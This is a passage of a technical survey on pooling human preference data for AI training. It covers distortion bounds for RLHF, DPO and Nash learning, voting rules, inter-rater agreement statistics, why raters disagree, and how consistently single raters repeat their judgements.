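Distortion is the ratio between what the best single policy could have given a population and what the method would give it, measured for the population where that ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that some population would get only a third of what a single policy could have given it. The method is assumed to have unlimited comparisons, so the loss comes from the kind of data rather than the amount.

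If each user supplies one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many possible answers. A population with β = 5 shows why. One special answer is worth 1 to 20% of users and nothing to everyone else. Each of the other answers is worth 0.1 to the remaining 80% and nothing to the 20%. The minority almost always picks the special answer, the majority picks against it 62% of the time, and the two effects cancel out, so the special answer wins half its comparisons. Every other answer also wins half. The data look like coin flips and contain no clue about which answer is special, even though its average utility is 0.20 and that of each other answer is 0.08. A method that has to guess among many answers will probably miss it, and lose a factor of about 2.5.

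As in the example with A and B, the S-shaped choice curve flattens as utility gaps grow, which means that many people with mild preferences can outvote a few with strong ones. If win rates rose in a straight line with utility, the pooled comparisons would correctly reflect average utilities.

The table gives the unavoidable distortion for several values of β, along with the most that RLHF can lose when nothing holds the policy near its starting point.

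| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 0 over one worth 1 | Unavoidable distortion | Upper limit for RLHF without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The problem gets worse as people make fewer mistakes, because mistakes show how strongly people feel, as with a single rater. Gölz and colleagues suggest that a user might pick the worst possible answer over the best one 1% of the time. This implies a β of about 4.6 and an unavoidable distortion of 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case.

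A second comparison from each user could help if the developer keeps track of which choices came from the same person. In the coin-flip population, the special answer would win both of one user's comparisons 31% of the time, against 25% for any other answer, because its supporters are so consistent. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that, under fairly mild assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the whole mix of preferences in a population. Standard RLHF discards this information. The lower bound holds however many comparisons each user makes for methods that, like RLHF, avoid answers that lose every head-to-head vote.

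### Why RLHF and DPO can do worse

Without a KL penalty, RLHF always gives the answer with the highest Borda count. Its distortion is then at most the square of the unavoidable amount, and for large β it is at least about β, which is twice the unavoidable amount. DPO is equivalent to RLHF in this model, so it has the same distortion.

Keeping the policy near its starting point can make the loss much larger. Take three answers, a, b and c, with β = 5. For 97% of users, a is worth 0.2, b is worth 0 and c is worth 1. The other 3% value b at 1 and the rest at 0. Suppose c appears in the comparison data 150 times as often as a or b, perhaps because a different model wrote most of the answers. Almost every comparison involving a or b is then against c. In those comparisons, b wins 3.6% of the time, because the 3% strongly prefer it, and a wins 3.2%. The reward model therefore scores b above a,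 although a would win 71% of direct comparisons with b.

This wouldn't matter if the policy could give c. But if the starting model almost never writes c and the limit on drift keeps it that way, training can only shift probability between a and b. It moves probability to b, which gives an average utility of 0.03 instead of 0.19. Gölz and colleagues prove that the loss in cases like this grows exponentially with β. If the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently, so that some answers are mostly compared with particular others, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit at any β.

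These failures occur only when the comparison data look very unlike the starting model's own output. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) shows that this mismatch, not disagreement among users, causes the exponential loss. In a version of RLHF that cuts off extreme reward scores, distortion grows only in proportion to β when the compared answers come from the starting model, and no method can do better by more than a constant factor. When the answers come from elsewhere, distortion grows roughly as β times the logarithm of the mismatch, so even a thousandfold difference in how often an answer appears contributes a factor of only about 7. The exponential result therefore matters mainly to developers who reuse comparisons of other models' answers, and it is a weak argument against RLHF in general.

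### Nash learning from human feedback

Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't use scores, called Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF). Developers train a model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then look for a policy that no other permitted policy can beat more than half the time. This can be seen as a game between two policies, won by the one that writes the answer people prefer. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching. In practice, developers approximate it by training a policy against earlier versions of itself.

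For a single prompt with no limit on drift, the result is a maximal lottery, a 20th-century voting rule that can return probabilities instead of a single winner. If one answer wins every head-to-head vote, the lottery always gives that answer. If the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the lottery gives each of the three some probability. Such a cycle can occur even when each person's preferences are consistent.

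It is unclear how often this matters. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that such cycles become almost certain as the pool of raters grows, if preferences are general enough. But real preferences often have more structure. If people differ only in their ideal answer length and like answers less the further they are from it, majority preferences can't form a cycle.

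NLHF reaches the unavoidable distortion exactly, whatever the starting policy and however far training may move from it. The proof uses an inequality that bounds the S-curve by straight lines. For any answers x and y,

P(x chosen over y) − 1/2 ≤ β × [L × avg(x) − ℓ × avg(y)]

where avg is average utility, L = 1/4 is the slope of the curve at zero, and ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β is its average slope between 0 and β. Let x come from the Nash policy and y from the policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half the time, so the left side is at least zero, and the best average utility is at most L/ℓ times the Nash policy's. That ratio equals the lower bound. The corresponding proof for Borda has to compare both answers with a typical answer from the pool, so it uses the inequality twice, which is where the square comes from.

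In the example with a, b and c, NLHF would use the direct comparisons between a and b and choose a, but it needs enough of them, and they are very rare there. NLHF's better guarantee for the worst population also doesn't mean a better result for every population. With the original 60% and 40% groups, A wins 56% of comparisons, so the Nash policy always gives A, just as RLHF does under strong optimisation pressure.

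### Different answers for different groups

No single policy serves both of those groups well. Always giving B yields an average utility of 0.36, but a chatbot that could identify each user's group could give everyone their favourite and reach 0.66. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, observe that chatbots with user accounts often have this kind of information from settings and saved memories.

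Because real groups overlap, a developer can't simply run NLHF once for each: a user who is young, a parent and a coffee expert can receive only one answer. Treating every combination of 20 groups separately could mean about a million learning problems, most with hardly any data. Brodkey and colleagues instead keep one lottery over answers and one weight for each group. When a new user arrives, their method mixes the lotteries of the user's groups, collects one comparison and updates those groups. The final policy averages the mixtures from all rounds. With enough data, every group gets the same guarantee that NLHF gives the whole population, measured against the best single lottery for that group. The loss nearly disappears for a group whose members share a favourite that the policy is free to give.

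They tested this on ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people in the Great American Coffee Taste Test, using the ratings as utilities. They simulated one comparison for each person in the training data and measured the results on people they had held back. The six overlapping groups they looked at were the whole population and groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. For the worst-served group, the ratio of best achievable to actual utility averaged 1.08 with the new method and 1.28 with NLHF. Serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12, so the worst-served group did worse under NLHF, which learns one policy for the whole population, than with no learning at all.

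The simulated raters in that test never made mistakes, and there is no theoretical guarantee for that case. With β = 4, the figures were similar (1.09 and 1.27). Brodkey and colleagues also had an AI model rate six explanations of why the sky is blue while playing 16 different personas, which gave figures of 1.07 and 1.36. These losses are far smaller than the worst cases in the proofs, where the factor can reach 2.07 at β = 4. But the researchers chose the coffee groups partly by judgement after seeing some of the data, and they kept every policy fairly close to random serving, which limits how large the ratios can get. Choosing among four coffees is also very different from comparing a chatbot's open-ended answers.

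### Is average utility the right goal?

All these ratios make sense only if different people's utilities can be added together. In the 60% and 40% example, B is better only if the smaller group's 0.9 and the larger group's 0.5 are in the same unit, and comparisons can't show whether they are. Suppose the smaller group actually values B at 0.5 but chooses more sharply, with β = 9. Its members would make the same choices as before, since 9 × 0.5 = 5 × 0.9, but A would now have the higher average utility, at 0.30 against 0.20. Gölz and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that everyone has the same β, which simplifies the mathematics but is hard to check.

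Maximising average utility also gives more influence to people who feel more strongly. This helps the students who need the Pell Grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. A Borda count gives everyone about the same say, so someone who believes in one person, one vote might prefer it.

Others would prioritize fairness over average utility. Suppose one answer gives everybody a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but many people would prefer the first answer. Developers can't pursue fairness with only one comparison per person, because an evenly divided population produces the same 50% win rate as one in which nobody cares which answer they get. Gölz and colleagues treat high average utility as necessary but not sufficient for serving a varied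 population. That is a sensible minimum for questions like which explanation is clearer, but it is less obviously sensible when one group's gain is another's serious loss.

### Choosing the rule openly

Since any way of pooling comparisons favours some people over others, Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose it deliberately, with help from social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences into decisions. In their example, 23 voters rank three options, and three well-known rules produce three different winners from the same rankings. The Borda count elects C. Instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places, elects A. Ranked pairs, which drops the narrowest majority when majorities form a circle, elects B.

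Theory can't identify one correct rule for combining people's rankings, but it can show developers what each rule gives up. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship always meets three conditions: it turns people's rankings into a consistent group ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options solely by how people rank those two. A Borda count fails the third condition, which is how green could affect the contest between red and blue.

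Conitzer and colleagues suggest asking a jury to rank the answers to each prompt and combining the rankings by a declared voting rule before training the reward model. Alternatively, developers could train a model to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, simulate a representative population, and combine the predicted ratings by a stated formula. This would separate the choice of whom to ask from the choice of how to weigh their replies. Current practice mixes the two. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a policy trained on the pooled choices of unrepresentative contractors follows an implicit voting rule, not society's preferences.

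A drawback of openness is that people who know the rule can try to exploit it. If two raters give an answer 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves 3, the average is 5. The third rater can lower the average to 4 by reporting 0. Using the median would prevent this trick, but every reasonable voting rule, including the Borda count, sometimes rewards a dishonest vote. Paid raters probably have little reason to vote dishonestly, unlike activists or companies who care what a widely used chatbot tells people.

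Voting theory also doesn't carry over to RLHF unchanged, as *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) points out. An election chooses among a few listed candidates, whereas a reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared. It relies on features that answers share, and this can violate a basic requirement of voting rules. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a proof that a reward model limited to a weighted sum of fixed features can score one answer above another even when every rater prefers the other, because the weights that best fit the rest of the data get that pair wrong. So a developer who announces a voting rule would still have to test whether the trained model follows it.

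## How often raters agree, and why they disagree

The theory of pooling assumes that people want different things. To measure how far this is true of the raters behind real datasets, researchers usually start with percent agreement, the share of pairs on which two raters working separately choose the same answer. Two raters choosing at random would agree on 50% of pairs on average.

### The first figures

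Agreement between raters and researchers was low in an early OpenAI project where the two groups had different ideas of a good summary. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that raters matched the researchers' pick of the best of four texts 46% of the time for summaries and 38% of the time for a sentiment task, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

Stiennon and colleagues, who supervised their raters closely, found that the raters agreed with each other on 73% of pairs. The researchers agreed with each other no more often, so more training for raters would probably not have raised the figure much. Ouyang and colleagues report 73% agreement among the raters who supplied their training data and 77% among a second group, who had not taken the screening test.

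*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a lower figure for Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, with about 63% agreement between the company's researchers and its raters. The researchers had largely let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They also chose which raters to keep by spot-checking the quality of their writing rather than by measuring agreement.

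### What 63% implies

Suppose that each pair has an answer most people favour, and that every rater picks it with the same chance p, independently of the others. Two raters agree if both pick it or both miss it:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 63% implies that a choice matches the majority view with probability p of about 0.75, so roughly one choice in four goes against it. At 73% agreement, p is 0.84, and about one choice in six goes against the majority.

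The calculation assumes that everyone has the same p, but Anthropic's 63% measures agreement between two groups, its researchers and its raters. If the researchers always picked the favoured answer, the raters' p would be only 0.63. The calculation also assumes that all pairs are equally hard. If everyone agreed on 26% of pairs and chose at random on the other 74%, agreement would again be 63%. We also can't tell from p why people depart from the majority. If three quarters of raters always liked detailed answers and the rest always liked brief ones, agreement would be about 63% even if no one made a mistake.

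Collecting more choices per pair helps in only some of these cases. When Stiennon and colleagues replaced single choices with the majority choice of three raters, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. With the same p for everyone, the formula predicts a rise to 78%, while a mixture of unanimous pairs and coin flips predicts no rise. The result is evidence that most pairs have a favoured answer. It doesn't show whether disagreement comes from random errors or a stable minority taste, because three raters drawn from two groups with different tastes will usually include at least two from the larger group.

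### Correcting for chance

Percent agreement misleads when one verdict is much more common than the others. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of when a chatbot should use what it remembers about a user, includes an extreme case. On one question, two raters agreed in 97.75% of their judgements. But both gave the same verdict nearly every time, and two people handing out verdicts at those rates without looking would have agreed in 97.77%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

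κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The two raters' κ was −0.01.

Preference comparisons rarely have this problem, since the better answer is about as likely to be on the left as on the right. Chance agreement is then 50%, and κ is twice the agreement rate, minus one. Anthropic's 63% agreement gives a κ of 0.26, and 73% gives 0.46. If raters can also declare a tie, chance agreement is usually lower, so percentages from two-way and three-way choices are not directly comparable.

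When a dataset records how strongly raters prefer an answer, researchers often use a weighted κ that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. A four-point disagreement therefore counts sixteen times as much as a one-point disagreement. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha can measure agreement among more than two raters.

### Agreement depends on the task and on the filter

Agreement varies with what people are judging, and it has not risen steadily since these early projects. Student raters for *RMB* (2024) agreed 86% of the time on harmlessness and 70% on helpfulness. In *HREF* (2024), agreement averaged 67% but ranged from about 60% to 74% across 11 kinds of task, even though every rater had first passed a test with easy pairs.

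For *GDPval* (2025), professionals compared work from their own occupation and averaged over an hour per comparison. They agreed 71% of the time, about as often as Stiennon and colleagues' raters did on short summaries. *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports 77% to 80% agreement among three doctoral students who compared answers in Chinese.

Raters agree much less about persuasion and emotion. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people agreed on which argument was more persuasive only 56% of the time. The three raters in *AttuneBench* (2026), who compared chatbots' replies in emotional conversations, averaged 58% agreement, and one pair agreed slightly less than chance. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) found moderate agreement on dialogues about dementia care, as did *SHARD* (2026) on which of two answers was more helpful.

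Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report the highest recent figure, a weighted κ of 0.89, in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They collected three to five ratings per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped pairs on which even those three were far apart. They credit the result partly to strict recruitment and quality control, but this selection would raise κ whatever the raters did. If five raters chose between only A and B, at least three would always agree, so keeping three matching ratings would produce perfect agreement even if everyone had chosen at random. A finer rating scale weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

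In *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier dataset in the series, κ for helpfulness scores rose from 0.47 to 0.71 after similar selection and further checks. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues later converted all the individual ratings, including those left out of the original release, into preferences between answers and found a κ of 0.39.

| Year | Source | Who judged what | Percent agreement | κ or alpha |
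|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Researchers and raters, best of four summaries | 46% (chance 25%) | – |
| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | Raters, summaries | 73% | – |
| 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | Two groups of raters, general requests | 73% and 77% | – |
| 2022 | *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Researchers and raters, chatbot replies | 63% | – |
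| 2024 | *RMB* | Students, helpfulness and harmlessness | 70% and 86% | – |
| 2024 | *HREF* | Screened raters, 11 kinds of task | 67% | – |
| 2024 | Zhang and colleagues | MultiPref, all ratings | – | 0.27 (weighted) |
| 2024 | Zhang and colleagues | HelpSteer2, all ratings | – | 0.39 (weighted) |
| 2025 | Wang and colleagues | HelpSteer3, after filtering | – | 0.89 (weighted) |
| 2025 | Jin and colleagues | Doctoral students, Chinese answers, ties allowed | 77–80% | – |
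| 2025 | *GDPval* | Professionals, work from their own field | 71% | – |
| 2026 | *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Raters, persuasiveness of arguments | 56% | 0.12 |
| 2026 | *AttuneBench* | Three raters, emotional conversations | 58% | −0.02 to 0.23 |
| 2026 | *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | Three raters per pair, dementia care | – | 0.52 |
| 2026 | *SHARD* | Three raters per pair, helpfulness, ties allowed | – | 0.48 |

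### Ten reasons for a split

Most public datasets can't be used to find out why raters disagree. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) point out in *Position* that the major ones either use a single rater per pair or merge several choices into one label. Zhang and colleagues released the individual ratings behind two existing datasets, with help from the datasets' creators. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four of its 189 raters. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs and roughly 1,000 raters, with three to five raters scoring each answer from 1 to 5.

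The researchers say preferences diverge when raters disagree about which answer is better, leaving out pairs where no rater had more than a slight preference. By this definition, preferences diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. These shares depend partly on how many raters judge each pair, since adding raters makes disagreement more likely.

Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the split pairs and sorted the causes into ten types. A split can have more than one cause, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

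| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | "Pretend you are a PostgreSQL server": describe one or act as one | 20% | 22% |
| Length | Gold or silver necklace as a gift, in 356 words or 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Two styles of hot pot compared in a list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
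| Complexity | Schrödinger's cat, with more or less physics | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Physically disciplining a pet: object or list ways | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | A garbled sum: decline or attempt it | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | Two mistaken answers about number theory | 14% | 24% |

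They conclude that most disagreement comes from personal taste or unclear requests, and only a minority from errors. If so, developers who treat dissenting choices as noise and keep only the majority's choice discard information about what people want. When a request is unclear, the chatbot could ask what the user meant, but clarification won't settle a difference in taste, such as which of two bean recipes is the better poem.

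The evidence for this conclusion is good but indirect, because the researchers inferred the causes from the answers and did not ask the raters. When three of the researchers labelled the same 50 split pairs from each dataset, their agreement (κ) was just under 0.6. None of the ten types covers a rater who clicked the wrong button or stopped reading. The error category covers only mistakes in the answers, which some raters miss or forgive. So the study shows that most split pairs contain a difference that reasonable people could disagree about, but not that this difference decided every choice.

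Xu and colleagues want datasets to preserve legitimate variation while reducing errors through clearer instructions and better interfaces. They acknowledge that legitimate variation is still hard to tell from error in practice.

### Reward models on split pairs

Zhang and colleagues also found that their reward models were about as confident on pairs that split raters as on pairs where raters agreed. They trained Bradley-Terry models on each dataset, using the majority's choice as the label, and tested them on at least 500 other pairs. On MultiPref, the model gave the answer it scored higher an average 79% chance of winning when raters had agreed and 80% when they had split. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 75% and 72%.

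Training on every individual choice made the MultiPref model less confident overall, but its confidence was still nearly the same for both kinds of pair (67% and 66%). In principle, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to every choice should give similar scores to two answers when raters split evenly between them. One possible reason this model doesn't is that it is trained on only a few choices per pair and has to generalise from features such as length, which most raters reward and some dislike.

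The researchers instead propose a distributional reward model, which predicts a range of scores for each answer. One version predicts a mean and a variance, so an answer that some people love and others hate can have a middling mean and a large variance. This version learns to match the proportions of raters who saw a tie, a slight preference or a strong one. A second version predicts how many raters would give an answer each score from 1 to 5, and flags the answer as divisive when both 1 and 5 are likely.

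Zhang and colleagues compared these models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen pair that raters split on gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen pair they agreed on. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Ordinary Bradley-Terry models reached 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, while the best distributional models reached 0.62 and 0.65. An earlier mean-and-variance method from Siththaranjan and colleagues reached 0.55 and 0.57, but was much worse at predicting which answer raters chose. The new mean-and-variance model predicted those choices as well as the ordinary model did.

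Even so, an AUROC of 0.65 means that the model ranks an agreed pair as more divisive than a split one about a third of the time. That is too unreliable to judge a single pair, but it can help to search a large collection. Zhang and colleagues used the second version to rank the prompts in WildBench, a test in which an AI judge scores chatbots' answers, and read the 50 that it rated most divisive. In 21 of them the dispute was over whether to comply or refuse, and the AI judge favoured complying every time. A developer who had chosen to refuse such requests would lose points, even though people are divided on whether to comply.

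### Who the raters are

If much of the disagreement is a matter of taste, the result of training depends on who the raters are. Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset came from 115 raters, and at one stage about 20 of them had produced roughly 80% of the data. HelpSteer3 used more than 6,400 people in 77 countries or regions. Xu and colleagues report that major developers nearly stopped describing their raters' backgrounds after 2022, so outsiders can seldom compare raters this way for commercial chatbots.

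*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records those backgrounds in detail for 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They talked with 21 language models and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines on what counted as a good answer. Some conversations were about the participant's values or a controversial topic. The British and American samples roughly match each country's census, but the participants as a whole still skew white, Western and educated, and all of them speak English.

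Participants mostly agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, but disagreed widely about whether a model should reflect their own values. Model rankings also depended on who the participants were. One model placed seven positions lower in Asia than overall, and another placed seven higher in Africa. Some of this variation is chance, because rankings based on only 100 people were noisy. People in different places also raised different topics, but this doesn't explain all the differences. Religious and irreligious participants who asked whether God exists still preferred different answers.

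Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. Non-white Americans rated the chosen model lower, on average, when 100 white Americans chose it than when a representative group of 100 did. Even the most popular model was the first choice of only 45% of the Americans who saw it beside up to three others.

Age may divide raters more than politics or ethnicity does. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 models. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55. As in PRISM, participants chose their own topics, so the age differences may partly reflect what younger and older people use chatbots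 for. Many of the lower-ranked models were also nearly tied, so small differences in preference could change their ranks.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) held the topic constant in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* by showing the same 60 prompts and prepared answers to 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The answers differed in the values they expressed, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. Preferences varied widely within every country, so a rater's nationality is a weak predictor of which answer they will choose.

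The same study found a reason why ordinary comparisons may understate disagreement. When 21 language models answered these prompts in English, almost all their answers leaned towards secular and individualist values, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. One grieving person might want a reply that draws on their faith, and another might want a secular one. If both answers in a pair are secular, the two people may agree on which is better written, and the data will not show that they wanted different things.

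### When raters agree on the wrong answer

High agreement can also come from a shared mistake. Anthropic's researchers told their raters that lying isn't helpful, yet the raters often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. If two raters both like links and neither clicks them, their agreement raises κ. Developers could get perfect agreement by telling everyone to choose the longer answer.

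AI judges agree with each other more than people do. Jin and colleagues had six language models compare the same Chinese answers as their three doctoral students, and most pairs of models agreed more than 90% of the time. The models agreed with the students 74% to 90% of the time, which Jin and colleagues take as a sign that AI judgements reflect human preferences. This is reasonable evidence that they reflect those three students' preferences. The models' agreement with each other is much weaker evidence that they chose correctly, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

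## Whether one rater gives the same answer twice

When two raters disagree, each may hold a steady view, or one of them may have chosen an answer they would reject on another day. Researchers can check by showing the same person the same pair again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that few datasets allow this check, because raters seldom judge the same answer twice.

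### Preferences made up on the spot

The political scientist Philip Converse (1964) compared the answers people gave to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, the answers were so weakly related that many people might as well have picked at random. Converse concluded that these people had no stable opinion to report, and his study became the classic evidence for such "non-attitudes". People may answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can change the results dramatically, and a plain choice between two answers doesn't include one.

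Other people have something to go on but work out their preference while answering. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments with pairs of gambles, one offering a good chance of a modest prize and the other a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argued that people often have no complete ranking in mind before somebody asks, and build one from whatever the question makes them notice. Setting a price, for example, may draw attention to the size of the prize.

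Repeating a question is a good way to detect non-attitudes, because raters with no view will often contradict themselves. It works poorly for constructed preferences, because a rater may construct the same preference each time and change it only when the wording or layout changes.

A constructed preference can still be useful for training. Suppose a rater would choose answer A in 75% of the situations in which they might be asked. The Bradley-Terry model turns this into a score gap of 1.1, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often a fair description of a weak preference. The rater may weigh detail against brevity a little differently each time. But the model would fit the same gap if A won 75% of the time because it usually appeared first, or because a word in the instructions happened to favor it. The reward model would then have learned an effect of the questionnaire's design.

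### The same pair, three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether raters repeat their choices. In the main study, 87 people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair drew on stored facts about the person, and the other did not. Ten participants came back three days later and judged some of their pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

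They picked the same side in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They repeated their choice in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had originally called an answer "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better".

The formula for agreement between two raters also works for one person judging twice. Someone who independently picks their usual favourite 80% of the time would repeat their choice in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. The formula fits only approximately because participants could also answer "about the same". Anyone who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as not repeating their choice, even though they hadn't reversed it.

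An 80% lean corresponds to a score gap of about 1.4, so the Bradley-Terry model can handle inconsistency of this size. But as with two raters, the same 68% agreement would appear if people had a fixed preference on 36% of pairs and guessed on the rest. Asking a third time wouldn't distinguish these cases, since all three choices would match on 52% of pairs in both. With four judgements of each pair, all four would match on 41% of pairs if people had an 80% lean and 44% if they had fixed preferences on some pairs and guessed on the rest, so researchers would need a very large number of pairs to see the difference.

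The test was small. If the 75 cases were independent, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 57% and 78%, and the uncertainty is larger because only ten people supplied them. The gap between "much better" and "slightly better" could also be due to chance. Some of the conditions made consistency easier. Participants judged answers to their own questions, the researchers had selected pairs that differed substantially, and three days is short enough to remember some choices. Raters who compare two similar answers to a stranger's question may well be less consistent.

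Raters in Stiennon and colleagues' project agreed with each other on 73% of pairs. The tasks are too different to compare the figures directly, but if people repeat their own choices only 68% of the time, some of the disagreement between raters probably comes from people wavering rather than from differences in taste. Zhang and colleagues attributed most disagreement to taste and unclear requests, but they had no repeated judgements to check this against.

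*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only the "much better" choices to train and test its reward model, which left 291 of the 673 pairs on which participants had stated a preference. Developers who reduce every choice to a win or a loss give the choices a rater might reverse the same weight as those the rater would probably repeat.

The researchers also describe their reward model's 72.8% accuracy as approaching the 73.9% repeat rate, but a model's accuracy can exceed the repeat rate. If people pick their usual favourite about 85% of the time, they repeat themselves about 74% of the time, but a model that always predicted the usual favourite would be right about 85% of the time.

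### One person, very different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In Kirk and colleagues' PRISM dataset, participants scored chatbots' answers on a slider. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful they were. The researchers searched for similar prompts that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart.

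In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent by this definition, but the paper also reports that the median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs. These figures probably come from different sets of pairs. A robustness check in the same paper lists 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, of which 54.9% were inconsistent, much closer to the median rater's rate.

Neither figure measures how often people contradicted themselves, because the prompts had to match but the answers could differ. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs contained the same answer twice. PRISM participants could see answers from up to four models side by side, so someone who scored a good answer 80 and a bad one 50 was doing what the study asked.

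The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. 240 of 673 pairs (35.7%) counted as inconsistent, but the researchers later decided that some of the prompts did differ in harmfulness and that a careful rater should score them differently. By that analysis, raters in 106 of the 240 cases correctly scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher.

For a stricter test, the researchers took the 44 cases in PRISM where one person had given clearly different scores to the same answer from the same model. They sorted these into four types. They would have developers discard non-attitudes, ask better questions where preferences are constructed, and fix the task or screen the raters where the measurement failed. They would use only genuine preferences, including ones that aren't fully settled, for training as they are.

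| Type | What the chatbot did | Scores from one person | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answered "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help | 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | Stayed neutral on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement failure | Repeated a question about the end of the world word for word | 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | Agreed that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63 and 85 | 1 |

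The researchers picked these cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the result is not evidence that 57% of ratings are non-attitudes. Estimating how often people contradict themselves would also require counting the identical answers that they scored alike.

The sorting also depends on judgement. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges ended up as non-attitudes, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as support for their categories. But they had already decided that such exchanges give people nothing to have a preference about, so the result largely follows from that decision. The person who scored the greeting 10, 50 and 100 may have been comparing it with the other answers on the screen. The example is still a good reason to be cautious about training on scores for trivial exchanges.

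### When the wording changes

Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms to test whether wording affects people's scores. They found three pairs of prompts that they considered the same request in different words. A person's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases, but more than 30 points apart in 16.7%.

In the most extreme case, the same person scored one prompt 100 and the other 0. The first asked for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and rapidly increase reactivity while ignoring alarms. The second asked for a plan to maximise the reactor's power output by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

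Ghafouri and colleagues call this a constructed preference. Raters could equally have misunderstood the request, since maximising power output may sound like ordinary engineering to someone who doesn't know what boron does in a reactor. Either way, the wording lowered the average score for the reactor prompts from 79.6 to 64.7, so people tended to shift in the same direction, and collecting more scores would not remove the difference.

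Another pair of prompts asked how to find weaknesses in an app, once with reference to a security researcher and once from someone studying security testing. Individuals were almost as inconsistent as on the reactor prompts, with 22.2% giving scores more than 30 points apart, compared with 24.2%. But the average scores were 48.2 and 49.3, so the changes cancelled out and pooling many raters would work well. Two pairs of prompts can therefore produce similar individual inconsistency but very different errors in a reward model.

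These comparisons rest on seven pairs of prompts in total, and a single researcher decided which of them were equivalent.

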